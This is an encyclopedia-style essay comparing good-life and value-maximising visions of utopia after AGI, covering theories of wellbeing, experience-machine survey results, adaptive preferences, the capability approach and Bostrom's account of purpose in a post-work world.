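# A good life or the best possible outcome: visions of utopia after artificial general intelligence

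## What the question is and the terms it needs

The debate about utopia after artificial general intelligence (AGI) concerns what a society should aim for once AI can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Until now, scarcity has settled much of that question, because most people have had to spend most of their lives working to get by. If AGI ends scarcity and the need for labour, people will have to decide how to use the resulting wealth. Writers give two kinds of answer. Supporters of a good-life vision judge a future by whether everyone in it lives well and is free from serious suffering, while supporters of a maximising vision judge it by how close it comes to the greatest achievable amount of value.

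### Two futures

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) and his co-author Fin Moorhouse describe a future of the good-life kind, which they call the common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, they do not suffer needlessly, and they can choose from many different groups and cultures. Science and technology advance without putting the world at risk. People bargain and collaborate instead of fighting. They have reversed the damage to the environment, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

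MacAskill and Moorhouse built this to test the view that abundance and individual freedom are roughly all a great future needs, and do not present it as their ideal. They call that view easygoing liberalism and go on to argue against it.

In the other future, builders with the same technology settle distant star systems and turn the matter and energy there into whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. What they build depends on what is valuable. If only pleasant experience counts, they might fill galaxies with what MacAskill calls "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth (the extreme case is usually called hedonium). If knowledge and friendship also count, they would design minds rich in those goods and run as many as the resources allow. A maximiser therefore need not favour happiness machines, though the two often appear together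 in the literature.

The common-sense utopia is a success by the good-life standard, even if nobody ever leaves the solar system. A maximiser may count the same society as a near-total loss, because a flourishing galaxy could, by MacAskill's estimate, be worth billions of times as much as a future that stays around one star. A supporter of the good-life vision might find no suffering in a galaxy of happiness machines and still doubt that anyone there was living well.

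MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, put numbers on the maximising standard. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a eutopia is a future with at least 90% of a best feasible future's value. They use gambles to define these percentages. If a fifty-fifty gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is exactly as good as getting some lesser future for certain, then that lesser future is worth half as much as eutopia, with extinction as the zero point. They acknowledge that some moral views do not allow such comparisons, because on those views some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to others.

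### What has to be true for the choice to arise

People will face this choice only if AGI arrives and they survive it and are still able to choose, and none of this is certain. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030 at the Davos meeting of early 2026, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's report *Demis Hassabis για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who describes experts as divided over whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%.

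The next assumption is material abundance. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was optimistic that AI's medical advances would reach poor countries quickly, but only "hopeful, though not confident" that AI would bring growth fast enough to lift those countries above the current level of rich ones. Some advantages also stay scarce however much the economy grows. Rudolf and Florence, in a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out that part of the benefit of being clever comes from being cleverer than others, for instance when people compete for a fixed number of places. They expect status contests to continue after material scarcity ends, and perhaps to get fiercer, since people seem to compete hardest for status where their other needs are met. A maximiser would never quite have abundance, because any unused star could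 have produced something.

The assumption that the economy will stop needing human labour is more disputed. The dispute centres on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, provided that each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. Amodei accepts that this principle will protect workers for a while. As long as AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% makes the human worker more productive, and that 10% can expand until it employs almost everyone. Even if AI is better at the whole job, people can still have work if the AI is expensive to run on some tasks or uses different inputs. He expects physical work to remain open to people for some time. In the long run, though, he thinks AI will become so broadly effective and so cheap that comparative advantage will no longer apply. He allows that people might still be economically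 valuable in some way the usual models miss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a stronger idea, the post-instrumental condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose, paid or unpaid.

Another assumption is that people will be able to alter minds and design new ones. A modest version is hardly controversial, since drugs already change mood and attention. The much stronger version that matters here is that engineers could cheaply choose what a being enjoys, wants and finds meaningful.

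Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and may have experiences and interests, are the most speculative item. MacAskill says only that there may be vast numbers of them, and that if so they will probably far outnumber biological beings. He thinks owners might treat beings with interests as mere software, but also that a fast-growing digital population with full voting rights might soon outvote humanity, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. Philosophers of mind have not settled whether a program can have experiences.

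The maximising vision depends on these assumptions more than the other does. A society could pursue good lives for everyone with unaltered human beings and no digital minds. Without altered humans or digital minds, the maximising vision is much less strange. If only people can carry value and people stay roughly as they are, the most efficient producers of value look much like healthy, happy people, and the main remaining dispute is how many of them there should be. Space settlement matters for the same reason. MacAskill thinks it is feasible and even likely, and possibly only years or decades away if AI sets off explosive industrial growth.

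### Wellbeing, axiology and the total view

Both visions need an account of wellbeing, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers defend three standard theories of it.

- **Hedonism.** Only conscious experiences count: pleasant ones make a life better and unpleasant ones make it worse.
- **Desire satisfaction.** A life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants, in some suitable sense of wanting. MacAskill calls this preference-satisfactionism.
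- **Objective list.** Some things make a life better whether or not they please the person or answer to a desire. Knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty are typical entries.

In ordinary life the choice among them rarely matters. Money, health and education help people on all three theories, and the goods on the objective list mostly improve experience too. MacAskill stresses that this agreement is a contingent fact about the present world. Once designers can make a being that is blissful and friendless, or one that gets everything it wants and feels next to nothing, the theories give opposite verdicts on the same life. Flourishing is a related word, for wellbeing understood as several goods together, such as health, relationships, agency and meaning. (Forethought's essays use it differently, for the expected value of the whole future given that humanity survives.)

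A theory of wellbeing ranks lives, but ranking whole futures requires an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The best-known axiology in this debate is the total view, which holds that an outcome is better when it contains a greater sum of wellbeing. On this view, the value of an outcome is just *w*₁ + *w*₂ + …, where *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the wellbeing levels of everyone who ever lives.

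A well-known consequence of the total view is that it can favour a larger but much worse-off population. In an invented example, a hundred billion people with wellbeing of 90 each have a total of 9 trillion, while ten trillion people at a level of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 10 trillion. Critical-level views avoid that result by counting only the wellbeing above some positive threshold and subtracting any shortfall below it. With a threshold of 2, the smaller population scores 8.8 trillion and the larger one minus 10 trillion. Variable-value views, which combine the total with the average, can also favour the smaller population. None of these views is fringe, and MacAskill concludes that a civilisation acting on the wrong one could lose most of the value it could have achieved, even if everyone in it felt content.

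### What AI company leaders have described

The heads of the leading AI companies have mostly described benefits, and Amodei's account is still the longest. If things go right, he expects five to ten years of powerful AI to bring the defeat of most diseases, more biological and cognitive freedom, an escape from poverty for billions of people, and a renaissance of liberal democracy and human rights. He is much less sure of the political gains than the medical ones, because he sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy or peace. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that join it. He is fairly relaxed about meaning, which he thinks comes mostly from human relationships, and he thinks people can enjoy a hard task that a machine would do better. He finds the economy harder. He suspects that a universal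 basic income would be a small part of the solution, and says he has no clear answers. In January 2026 he published a sequel about the dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wrote it to jar readers who underestimate them, and that he remains optimistic that humanity will get through.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the future he expects in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity*, 2025). He concedes that jobs will go away, but he expects capabilities to rise just as quickly, so that "we'll all get better stuff" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). Zvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* thanks Altman for publishing the essay, then accuses him of trying to persuade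 readers that everything will be fine when, in Zvi's view, by default it will not. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarizes the essay's central thesis as "AI is all upside". This is a little unfair, since Altman also warns that a small misalignment multiplied across hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal of harm.

In February 2026, Ta Nea reported, Hassabis spoke of "radical abundance" and a new golden age of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with personalised medicine, new energy sources and eventually travel to the stars. In a July 2026 essay, he compares AGI to fire and electricity, says its impact could be perhaps ten times that of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and suggests that resources might stop being the limiting factor for human progress. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global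 standards body for frontier AI*, he also wrote that the whole of society, not just technologists, should deliberate on new economic models and human purpose in a post-scarcity world. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay by MacAskill, cites only scattered interviews for the views of Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and groups them with the others' under cures for disease, prosperity and better education.

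MacAskill objects there that such lists are "a far cry from a complete positive vision". He argues that AGI would transform society, not simply give people their present lives with more money and better health. Cures and cheap energy could exist in the common-sense utopia, in a dictatorship, and in a civilisation about to convert its galaxy into happiness machines. A list of benefits also doesn't show how to weigh them against each other when they conflict, as they would if faster AI development meant earlier cures but less time to build security and wisdom.

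The question of who that somebody is remains just as open. If the law lets whoever arrives first claim the resources of space, a handful of people may end up owning nearly everything that will ever be available. If everyone alive at the time got an equal share, much of it would go to people with no use for it, and some might go to people with harmful plans. MacAskill expects that any allocation would be a catastrophe according to at least one moral view.

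The criticism fits some of these leaders better than others. Amodei does address who should set the terms, though his answer (a coalition of democracies) will not please people outside it, and both he and Hassabis say that the questions about purpose and the economy are unsolved. In the leaders' defence, health and wealth are useful to nearly any society, whatever its aims, as Forethought agrees. In September 2026 the DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's venue for essays on what AGI means for humanity, published an essay on what the leaders leave out. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Stephen Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want. With the disasters of the twentieth century in mind, he asks for a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope".

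### The best outcome and what anyone may do to reach it

Those disasters are one reason to separate claims in axiology, about which future is better, from claims about right action, such as what we may do to bring that future about. The second kind follows from the first only if one accepts consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. MacAskill does not ask his readers to accept this view, and he says that what to do also depends on considerations such as the means used, the sacrifice required and special obligations to people alive now.

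His own example shows why the distinction matters. If most futures fall far short of the best, then a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than many guaranteed futures that almost anyone would find wonderful. MacAskill and Moorhouse deny that this is a recommendation to gamble with everybody's life. A person can think the gamble has the more valuable prospects and still think it would be wrong to take it, for instance because nobody may impose such a risk on others.

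The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Some people believe that how a society comes about affects how good it is. To allow for this view, Forethought defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so if a dictator seized power to build a paradise, the outcome might not be near-best even if life there were lovely. Other philosophers reject the idea that outcomes can be impartially better or worse. MacAskill replies that even they need some substitute for it to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion who are somewhat unhappy.

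A defender of the common-sense utopia can therefore argue that no feasible future is much better. Alternatively, they can accept that some are, but argue that nobody is entitled to override or endanger other people to reach them.

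## What makes a life go well once minds can be redesigned

The three theories of wellbeing mostly agree about how to help people today. A doctor who cures a woman's migraines ends her pain, gives her something she wants, and lets her read, work and see her friends again. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy partly because those goods are useful for almost any aim.

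Two changes could end the agreement. First, once everyone has as much health and wealth as they can use, a society has to decide what these goods are for. Second, technology would let designers aim at one kind of wellbeing far more precisely than medicine or schooling can. Forethought compares a life optimised for pleasure with one optimised for getting what one wants. At first, the same cures improve both lives. Later, each increase in pleasure might remove some of the person's wants, until the life resembles undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. A desire theorist could then say that the last increases in pleasure had made the life worse.

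### Happiness machines

MacAskill's happiness machines are the end point of optimising for pleasure. A hedonist would not count their lack of autonomy as a loss, and would say that each of them lives better than any human ever has if its bliss is strong enough. MacAskill notes that, if hedonism is true, a civilisation rich in friendship and discovery wastes resources that could have supported more happiness machines.

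An objective-list theorist would probably say that these beings have pleasure but none of the other goods, and so might think a future full of them had lost almost everything of value.

For a desire theorist, how well a redesigned being's life goes depends on which desires its designers give it. A being that feels bliss and wants only for it to continue gets everything it wants, so its life goes well. If it felt the same bliss but wanted nothing, its life would go neither well nor badly. It seems odd that the designers could turn an empty life into a perfect one by adding a single desire.

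Many people feel that something is wrong with all of these lives. Philosophers have long asked whether that feeling is evidence against hedonism, mostly using an example about an ordinary human being.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, described a device that stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks the experiences in advance and, once inside, takes them for real. Nozick rules out some distracting reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside and look after them, and readers should ignore the question of who services the machines. The argument against hedonism then goes like this:

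1. If hedonism is true, only how a life feels from the inside affects how well it goes.
2. The machine can supply a life that feels better than the one a person would otherwise have.
3. So if hedonism is true, a person would be better off plugging in for life.
4. Most people, thinking only of their own good, would refuse.
5. The best explanation of their refusal is that something besides experience makes a life go well.
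6. So hedonism is probably false.

Some philosophers have concluded that hedonism is false directly from people's refusal to plug into the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this doesn't follow, because what most people value need not be valuable (most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't making a mistake). The argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation, and that version depends on step 5.

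Nozick gave three reasons why people would refuse to enter the experience machine. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is not brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. In 1989 he added the example of a man who is happy because he believes that critics admire his work and his family loves him, when all of them are pretending, a life few parents would want for their child. Nozick thought that connection to reality matters whether or not anyone wants it, so he denied that the machine is bad merely because it leaves a desire unfulfilled. This view puts him closer to the objective-list theorists than to the desire theorists.

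Robert Nozick imagined supplementing his experience machine with a "transformation machine" that could first make someone brave and witty. He thought that people would still refuse to enter the experience machine. For a society that can redesign minds, the transformation machine is more realistic than the experience machine.

### What people choose when the question changes

Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine that a stranger comes to the door, tells them their whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug them. In the scenario, some students were told nothing about their real life, others that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and a third group that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people refuse Nozick's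 machine because they value reality, most of them should want to leave this one, at least when the life outside is pleasant.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave each student in a group of first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios. One was Nozick's own, and another concerned a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Students given this scenario had to say whether the machine or reality would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring the effects on his family and everyone else. Neither answer preserves the status quo, and the student's own life is not at stake.

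Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short version of Nozick's experience machine offer with a pill that produces the pleasant experiences without a tank or electrodes. The results are easiest to compare by the share of people who chose each.

| Scenario | Researchers | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | Weijers (79 students) | 16% |
| Short version of the offer | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
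| Already inside, real life not described | De Brigard (24 students) | 46% |
| Already inside, real life in prison | De Brigard (24 students) | 87% |
| Already inside, real life as a rich artist | De Brigard (24 students) | 50% |
| Boris, half his life in each | Weijers (77 students) | 55% |
| Experience pill | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |

The pill differs from the other tests in what people give up. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, people who take it still see the world as it is and deal with real people. But they give up having feelings that fit their circumstances. About half the participants were willing to do that, which matters for any plan to raise people's moods directly.

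### How far status quo bias explains the refusals

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias when the preference for keeping things as they are is irrational. His Monaco group is the best evidence for it, since half of them turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. With 24 students in a group, though, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The prison result is weaker evidence, because a person can value reality highly and still not want to live in prison. The encyclopedia cites only the prison result, which makes people seem more willing to reject reality than they were in the study as a whole.

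His design also biases answers towards the machine if people favour whatever they already have, because it tells them they already live in one. The Boris case avoids this, and acceptance there is still about 40 points higher than for Nozick's original. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 points of that gap to removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. On his own figures, status quo bias in the strict sense accounts for less than a third of the difference. Even that part is not very secure. In an earlier round, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris who had already spent half his life in one, compared with 48% of 93 for a Boris who had not, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance.

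Other distortions matter at least as much. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's offer gave reasons that contradicted the thought experiment's assumptions, such as a worry that the machine might not work. Some mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which bear on whether plugging in is right rather than whether it would be good for them. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the professional philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario in similar ways, compared with 39% of laypeople.

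The hedonist's reply uses all of this against step 5. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that intuitions come from fast, unconscious comparisons with past experience, so people cannot tell by introspection what caused them. People also tend to value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss, and accepting Nozick's offer means giving up everything they know. The reply succeeds if bias, fear of malfunction and concern for others explain the refusals as well as the value of reality does, whether or not anyone would enjoy the machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends this view, adding risk aversion to the biases and pointing to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

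Richard Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, has a good answer to part of this reply. He notes that Boris would have a far more enjoyable life in the machine, so someone who values both pleasure and reality could easily send him there. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives were equally happy, and 73 of the 81 people he surveyed online chose reality. According to the encyclopedia, the survey is fatally flawed because it offered no option for saying that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since Rowland asked people to explain their answers and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is what philosophers call the freebie problem. When choosing reality requires giving up no happiness, even a person who is 99% sure of hedonism has a reason to choose reality, in case hedonism is false. Rowland's result therefore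 suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

Basil Smith suspected that much of the resistance is about other people. In his view, someone who refuses to start again in an unfamiliar world may be rationally holding on to friends and places they value. Weijers later tested a version of this idea on American adults. When he offered them a machine with enhanced versions of their favourite people in it, 42% of 140 accepted. When he told another 101 people that all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own, 68% accepted. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) concludes that reality matters less to people than other people do. This gives hedonists little support, because both versions offered simulated friends and differed mainly in whether people's actual friends were still outside. If that difference matters to how well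 a life goes, then something other than experience matters too.

The surveys undermine the experience machine as a quick refutation of hedonism, which is how textbooks used it for decades. They do not show that hedonism is true, since most respondents seem to value both reality and pleasure and to be willing to trade some of one for the other. They also have limited bearing on happiness machines, beings designed from the start for bliss. A person entering Nozick's machine would have to give up family, projects and a history for an illusion, whereas a happiness machine has given up nothing and is not being deceived. This difference removes the influence of status quo bias, but also several of the reasons against plugging in. A critic of happiness machines therefore has to argue that a life without action or character is a poor one, even for a being that never had either.

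### Engineered contentment

Desire theories appear to do better. One reason to accept them, given in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), is the philosopher Peter Railton's requirement that whatever is good for a person must "resonate" with what that person values. Most people want real friends and real achievements, so on a desire theory the experience machine would be bad for them. But a minority do want to plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that they would be better off inside. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) questions the common assumption that Nozick's example counts only against hedonism. Redesign makes the problem worse, because an engineer could give anyone the desire to plug in and then satisfy it.

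An easier method would be to make people want less. Suppose that a woman has 40 desires and fulfils 30 of them, and engineers then alter her to have only five modest desires, all fulfilled. Her wellbeing has risen if it depends on the share of her desires that are fulfilled, which went from 75% to 100%, but has fallen if it depends on the number, which went from 30 to five. Engineers could also exploit a rule that counts fulfilled desires. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a drug that makes a person wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which is always available and gives no pleasure. Each dose fulfils a strong desire, but hardly anyone thinks the addict's life is improving. Parfit suggested counting only a person's preferences about their life as a whole, but engineers could alter those too.

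Something like this happens without any engineering. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He called this an adaptive preference, a want that shrinks to fit what is available without the person noticing. He distinguished it from the way Stoics or Buddhists deliberately try to want less. The economist Amartya Sen argued that such adaptation makes contentment a poor guide to how the very poor are doing. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with under 3% of the widows, though the widows were unlikely to have been healthier. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who felt no anger at their condition until a government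 programme taught them what they were missing.

These cases suggest counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats the appeal to such "ideal" preferences as one of the main disputes within desire theories. This change works for Nussbaum's women, whose wants changed when they learned more, but it would not work for a servant designed to love serving. Forethought raises the possibility of digital minds that never complain and really do enjoy their servitude, even though it might be bad. Such a mind could know everything about its own design and the other lives open to it and still want to serve, because its desire doesn't rest on a mistake.

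Another repair counts only autonomous desires, those a person formed without manipulation and endorses on reflection. This works well for people who existed before their desires were altered. If a woman never agreed to the alteration and would have been horrified by it, her earlier self has a complaint that her later contentment doesn't answer. The earlier self's desires don't always settle the matter, however. A man with severe depression may want nothing before treatment, and no one thinks his recovery is worth less for that. But a being made from scratch has no earlier self, and its designers could build in the endorsement along with the desire. It isn't enough to object that the being didn't choose its desires, since no human chose the genes and upbringing that produced theirs.

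Under a simple desire theory, a being altered to want little has a good life if its few wants are satisfied. Revised versions of the theory avoid this conclusion only when there was already a person whom the change could wrong, or a mistake to correct. Anyone who thinks the contented servant still lacks something probably believes that some things are good for a person whether or not that person wants them.

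### Who writes the list

That is the objective-list view, and its best-known weakness is the reverse of the desire theorist's. *AI Wellbeing* objects that, on this view, something could add to a person's wellbeing while leaving them "utterly cold and uninterested". The list may also have no principle behind it, and a philosopher who likes knowledge may misjudge how much other people need it. This is tolerable in ordinary politics, where people can ignore the list. It is more serious when somebody uses the list to design a mind, because the taste of whoever wrote the list then becomes part of another being's character.

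In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that a good life for a human being consists in doing well what is characteristic of human beings, above all living by reason, just as a good flute player is one who plays the flute well. On this approach, human nature determines the list of things that make a life good, and philosophers only identify them. Friendship is on the list because human beings are social animals, and courage because they face danger.

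If engineers can change human nature, an Aristotelian has to say which nature sets the standard for a good life. One option is to keep the old one. People who no longer needed company would then be living badly if they lived alone, even if solitude suited them, and it isn't clear why their ancestors' needs should set the standard for them. The other option is to judge each being by its own nature, as we already do with animals. Nobody thinks a tiger is badly off for living alone. But then designers could guarantee a flourishing population by making beings with very simple natures, such as contented servants, who would count as excellent examples of their kind just by serving well.

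An Aristotelian might reply that some goods, such as understanding and acting for reasons, are good for any rational being, and that it is a loss to make a simple mind where a richer one was possible. The first claim is plausible. The second compares different kinds of life, which requires more than a description of one kind. Nozick quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Most readers agree with Mill, but they judge as people whose minds are more like Socrates's than the fool's.

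### Opportunities instead of outcomes

Sen and Nussbaum responded to adaptive preferences by changing what a society should provide. Their capability approach asks what a person is actually able to do and be, and doesn't ask how satisfied he or she feels. A capability is a real opportunity, and Sen and Nussbaum call its exercise a functioning. Someone who fasts for religious reasons and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011) Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities:

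- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which means forming and revising one's own idea of a good life
- affiliation with others
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

For adults, Nussbaum wants governments to secure the opportunity for each item on her list and let people decide whether to use it. A society should make it possible for everyone to form friendships, for example, but allow people to live in solitude if they prefer. This makes the question of who writes the list much less troubling, since people who dislike an entry can ignore it. In her early work, Nussbaum defended the list on openly Aristotelian grounds. Later she presented it as a political agreement that people of different religions and philosophies could accept for their own reasons,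 and said that it remained open to revision. The list therefore does not depend on human nature staying fixed, although some entries were clearly written for beings with human bodies. Practical reason, affiliation and play would apply to a digital mind more easily than bodily health.

The approach also gives a better account of what is wrong with engineered contentment. Nussbaum distinguishes the abilities a person has developed from the outside conditions that allow their use, and a full capability needs both. If engineers remove a man's ability to imagine another way of life, they have taken away his practical reason, even if the law still lets him live as he likes and he never complains. The case is harder if he can still imagine alternatives and think critically about them, but engineers have ensured that he never wants any. He seems to have the capability. A critic who thinks he has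 lost something would have to say how much a person must be able to care about an option for it to be a real one.

Railton's requirement also poses some difficulty for the capability approach. A contented being without practical reason counts as deprived by Nussbaum's standard, even if practical reason would mean nothing to it. She defends the approach as an account of what a just society owes its members, not a complete theory of wellbeing. A vision of the good life built on capabilities avoids prescribing how people should live, but it leaves open the possibility that people with every opportunity on the list will still live badly.

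### What the accounts still agree on

Severe suffering is bad on all these accounts. Hedonists object to the feeling itself, and desire theorists object because the sufferer badly wants it to stop. Most objective lists include freedom from pain. Suffering this severe also destroys capabilities, since a person in agony can do little but endure it. Exceptions arise only in artificial cases, such as a being designed to want its own pain.

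There is also a kind of life that is good on every account. The person living it enjoys it, would still want it with full information, has real friends and some understanding of the world, and could have lived differently. People in the common-sense utopia seem to live like that. A society that aimed at such lives wouldn't need to know which theory of wellbeing is true, although a hedonist would say that the same resources could have produced more pleasure.

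The accounts also agree on much of the practical work to be done for people much as they are now. Forethought imagines supporters of two rival theories each listing the improvements they want in order of priority, starting with eliminating easily curable diseases and then extreme poverty. Their lists might match for a long way down, but would begin to differ once the next improvement on one list required redesigning people in a way that took away something on the other.

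## Purpose when human effort is no longer needed

Many people would want a purpose as well as the kind of life that every theory of wellbeing approves of. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks whether people could still have a purpose in a "solved world", where they have built superintelligent AI safely, used it well and entered the post-instrumental condition. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he describes purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's different abilities. He leaves aside how anyone would reach such a world, though he thinks most people's time should go into that.

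Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton. People have always had things they needed to do, such as earning the rent or brushing their teeth, and these demands give a life its shape, as a shell holds an insect's soft parts together. He wonders what would happen to people's souls without these demands, and whether people would become contented "pleasure blobs".

### From losing a job to losing the reason to practise

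Most discussion of AI and purpose is about paid work. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and regards it as a relatively superficial problem, according to Hammerton's (2024) review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. "Deep redundancy" begins when machines are also better at the things people do for themselves and their families.

Under shallow redundancy, a piano teacher would lose her pupils to an AI tutor that is better than she is and costs almost nothing. If she still had an income, she could spend all day playing the cello, which she is now learning in her spare time. Bostrom thinks people in her position need a leisure culture, which would teach them to spend free time well on art, sport, nature, conversation and spiritual life. According to *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson's interview for the Independent, he would start with schools,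 because they now prepare children to be useful and efficient.

She might still want more than she has, but that wouldn't be a reason to look for work. Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want to own the longest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy them both, but neither could get a longer yacht by taking a job, because an AI would do the job better and more cheaply.

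Under deep redundancy, the woman wouldn't need to practice the cello either. In a five-page handout, Bostrom considers AI-directed brain editing that would write new skills straight into a person's mind. With that technology, she could go to bed a beginner and wake up a fine cellist. Exercise would also be unnecessary if tiny robots could condition her body while she slept.

How much she loses depends on what she wanted from the cello. Practice is now a waste of time if she only wanted to be able to play. But if she wanted to have learned by her own efforts, no shortcut can give her that, because brain editing supplies the skill without the effort. Engineers could add a memory of practising, but it would be false. Most learners probably want both, so practice would lose only part of its point. This fits a pattern that Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* draws from the book,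 which is that many activities people think they value for their own sake have a large practical component.

Raising a child is a harder case than the woman's cello practice, because insisting on doing it yourself may harm someone else. Parents gain time with their children under shallow redundancy. Under deep redundancy, however, an AI carer could be more patient and perceptive than any parent, and could even have whatever flaws are good for a child to live with. Bostrom finds it quite conceivable that you would then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". A father who insists on doing all the parenting himself because it gives his life purpose may therefore be harming his daughter.

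### Bostrom's lines of defence

Bostrom answers with what Cuthbertson calls five rings of defence against futility. Each adds something for people whom the others leave unsatisfied.

Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they know it only from drugs and other shallow thrills. With fully developed technology, it might be the most important single thing a utopia could offer. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, imagines a walk in the woods that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity. Engineers could also induce a sense of deep meaning, as some drugs already do, so nobody would have to feel bored or useless. But people could feel far more delight or meaning than an activity warrants. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), which Bostrom discusses,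 a man called Peer has rewired himself to delight in carving table legs. After more than a hundred thousand of them he is still delighted and doesn't feel bored, even though his life is as boring as ever.

Bostrom's next defence is the texture of experience, meaning everything in an experience besides how pleasant it is. A person might take pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding a truth or admiring goodness, with a mind improved enough to appreciate them far better than anyone can now. Some traditional pictures of heaven are like this. Such pleasure has a worthy object, which Peer's lacks, but a person who only appreciates things isn't doing much. Bostrom isn't sure whether a very long-lived person would eventually run out of profound things to appreciate. He suggests that people could adjust what they find interesting over time, and that humbler pleasures last better. The 162,330th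 cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be no worse than one drunk a century earlier.

Activities that people value for themselves fill that gap. People garden, dance, talk and play music without needing a result, and they can still do so when a machine does these things better. Alexander gives the example of a British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog and reads Jane Austen by the fire, and says nobody accuses him of cheating at life. But this defence protects an activity only to the extent that people value it for itself, and the cello student has just found out how much of her practice was for the result.

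Someone who misses striving can adopt an artificial purpose. A golfer, for example, takes up the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into 18 holes using only clubs. Bostrom says that utopians would likewise have to build limits on the permissible means into the goal itself. If the goal is to reach the summit of Everest on foot, teleporting there doesn't achieve it. Such limits restore effort, skill and the possibility of failure. They don't make the result matter to anyone who hasn't taken up the goal, which is why Bostrom allows that such purposes are in some sense fake.

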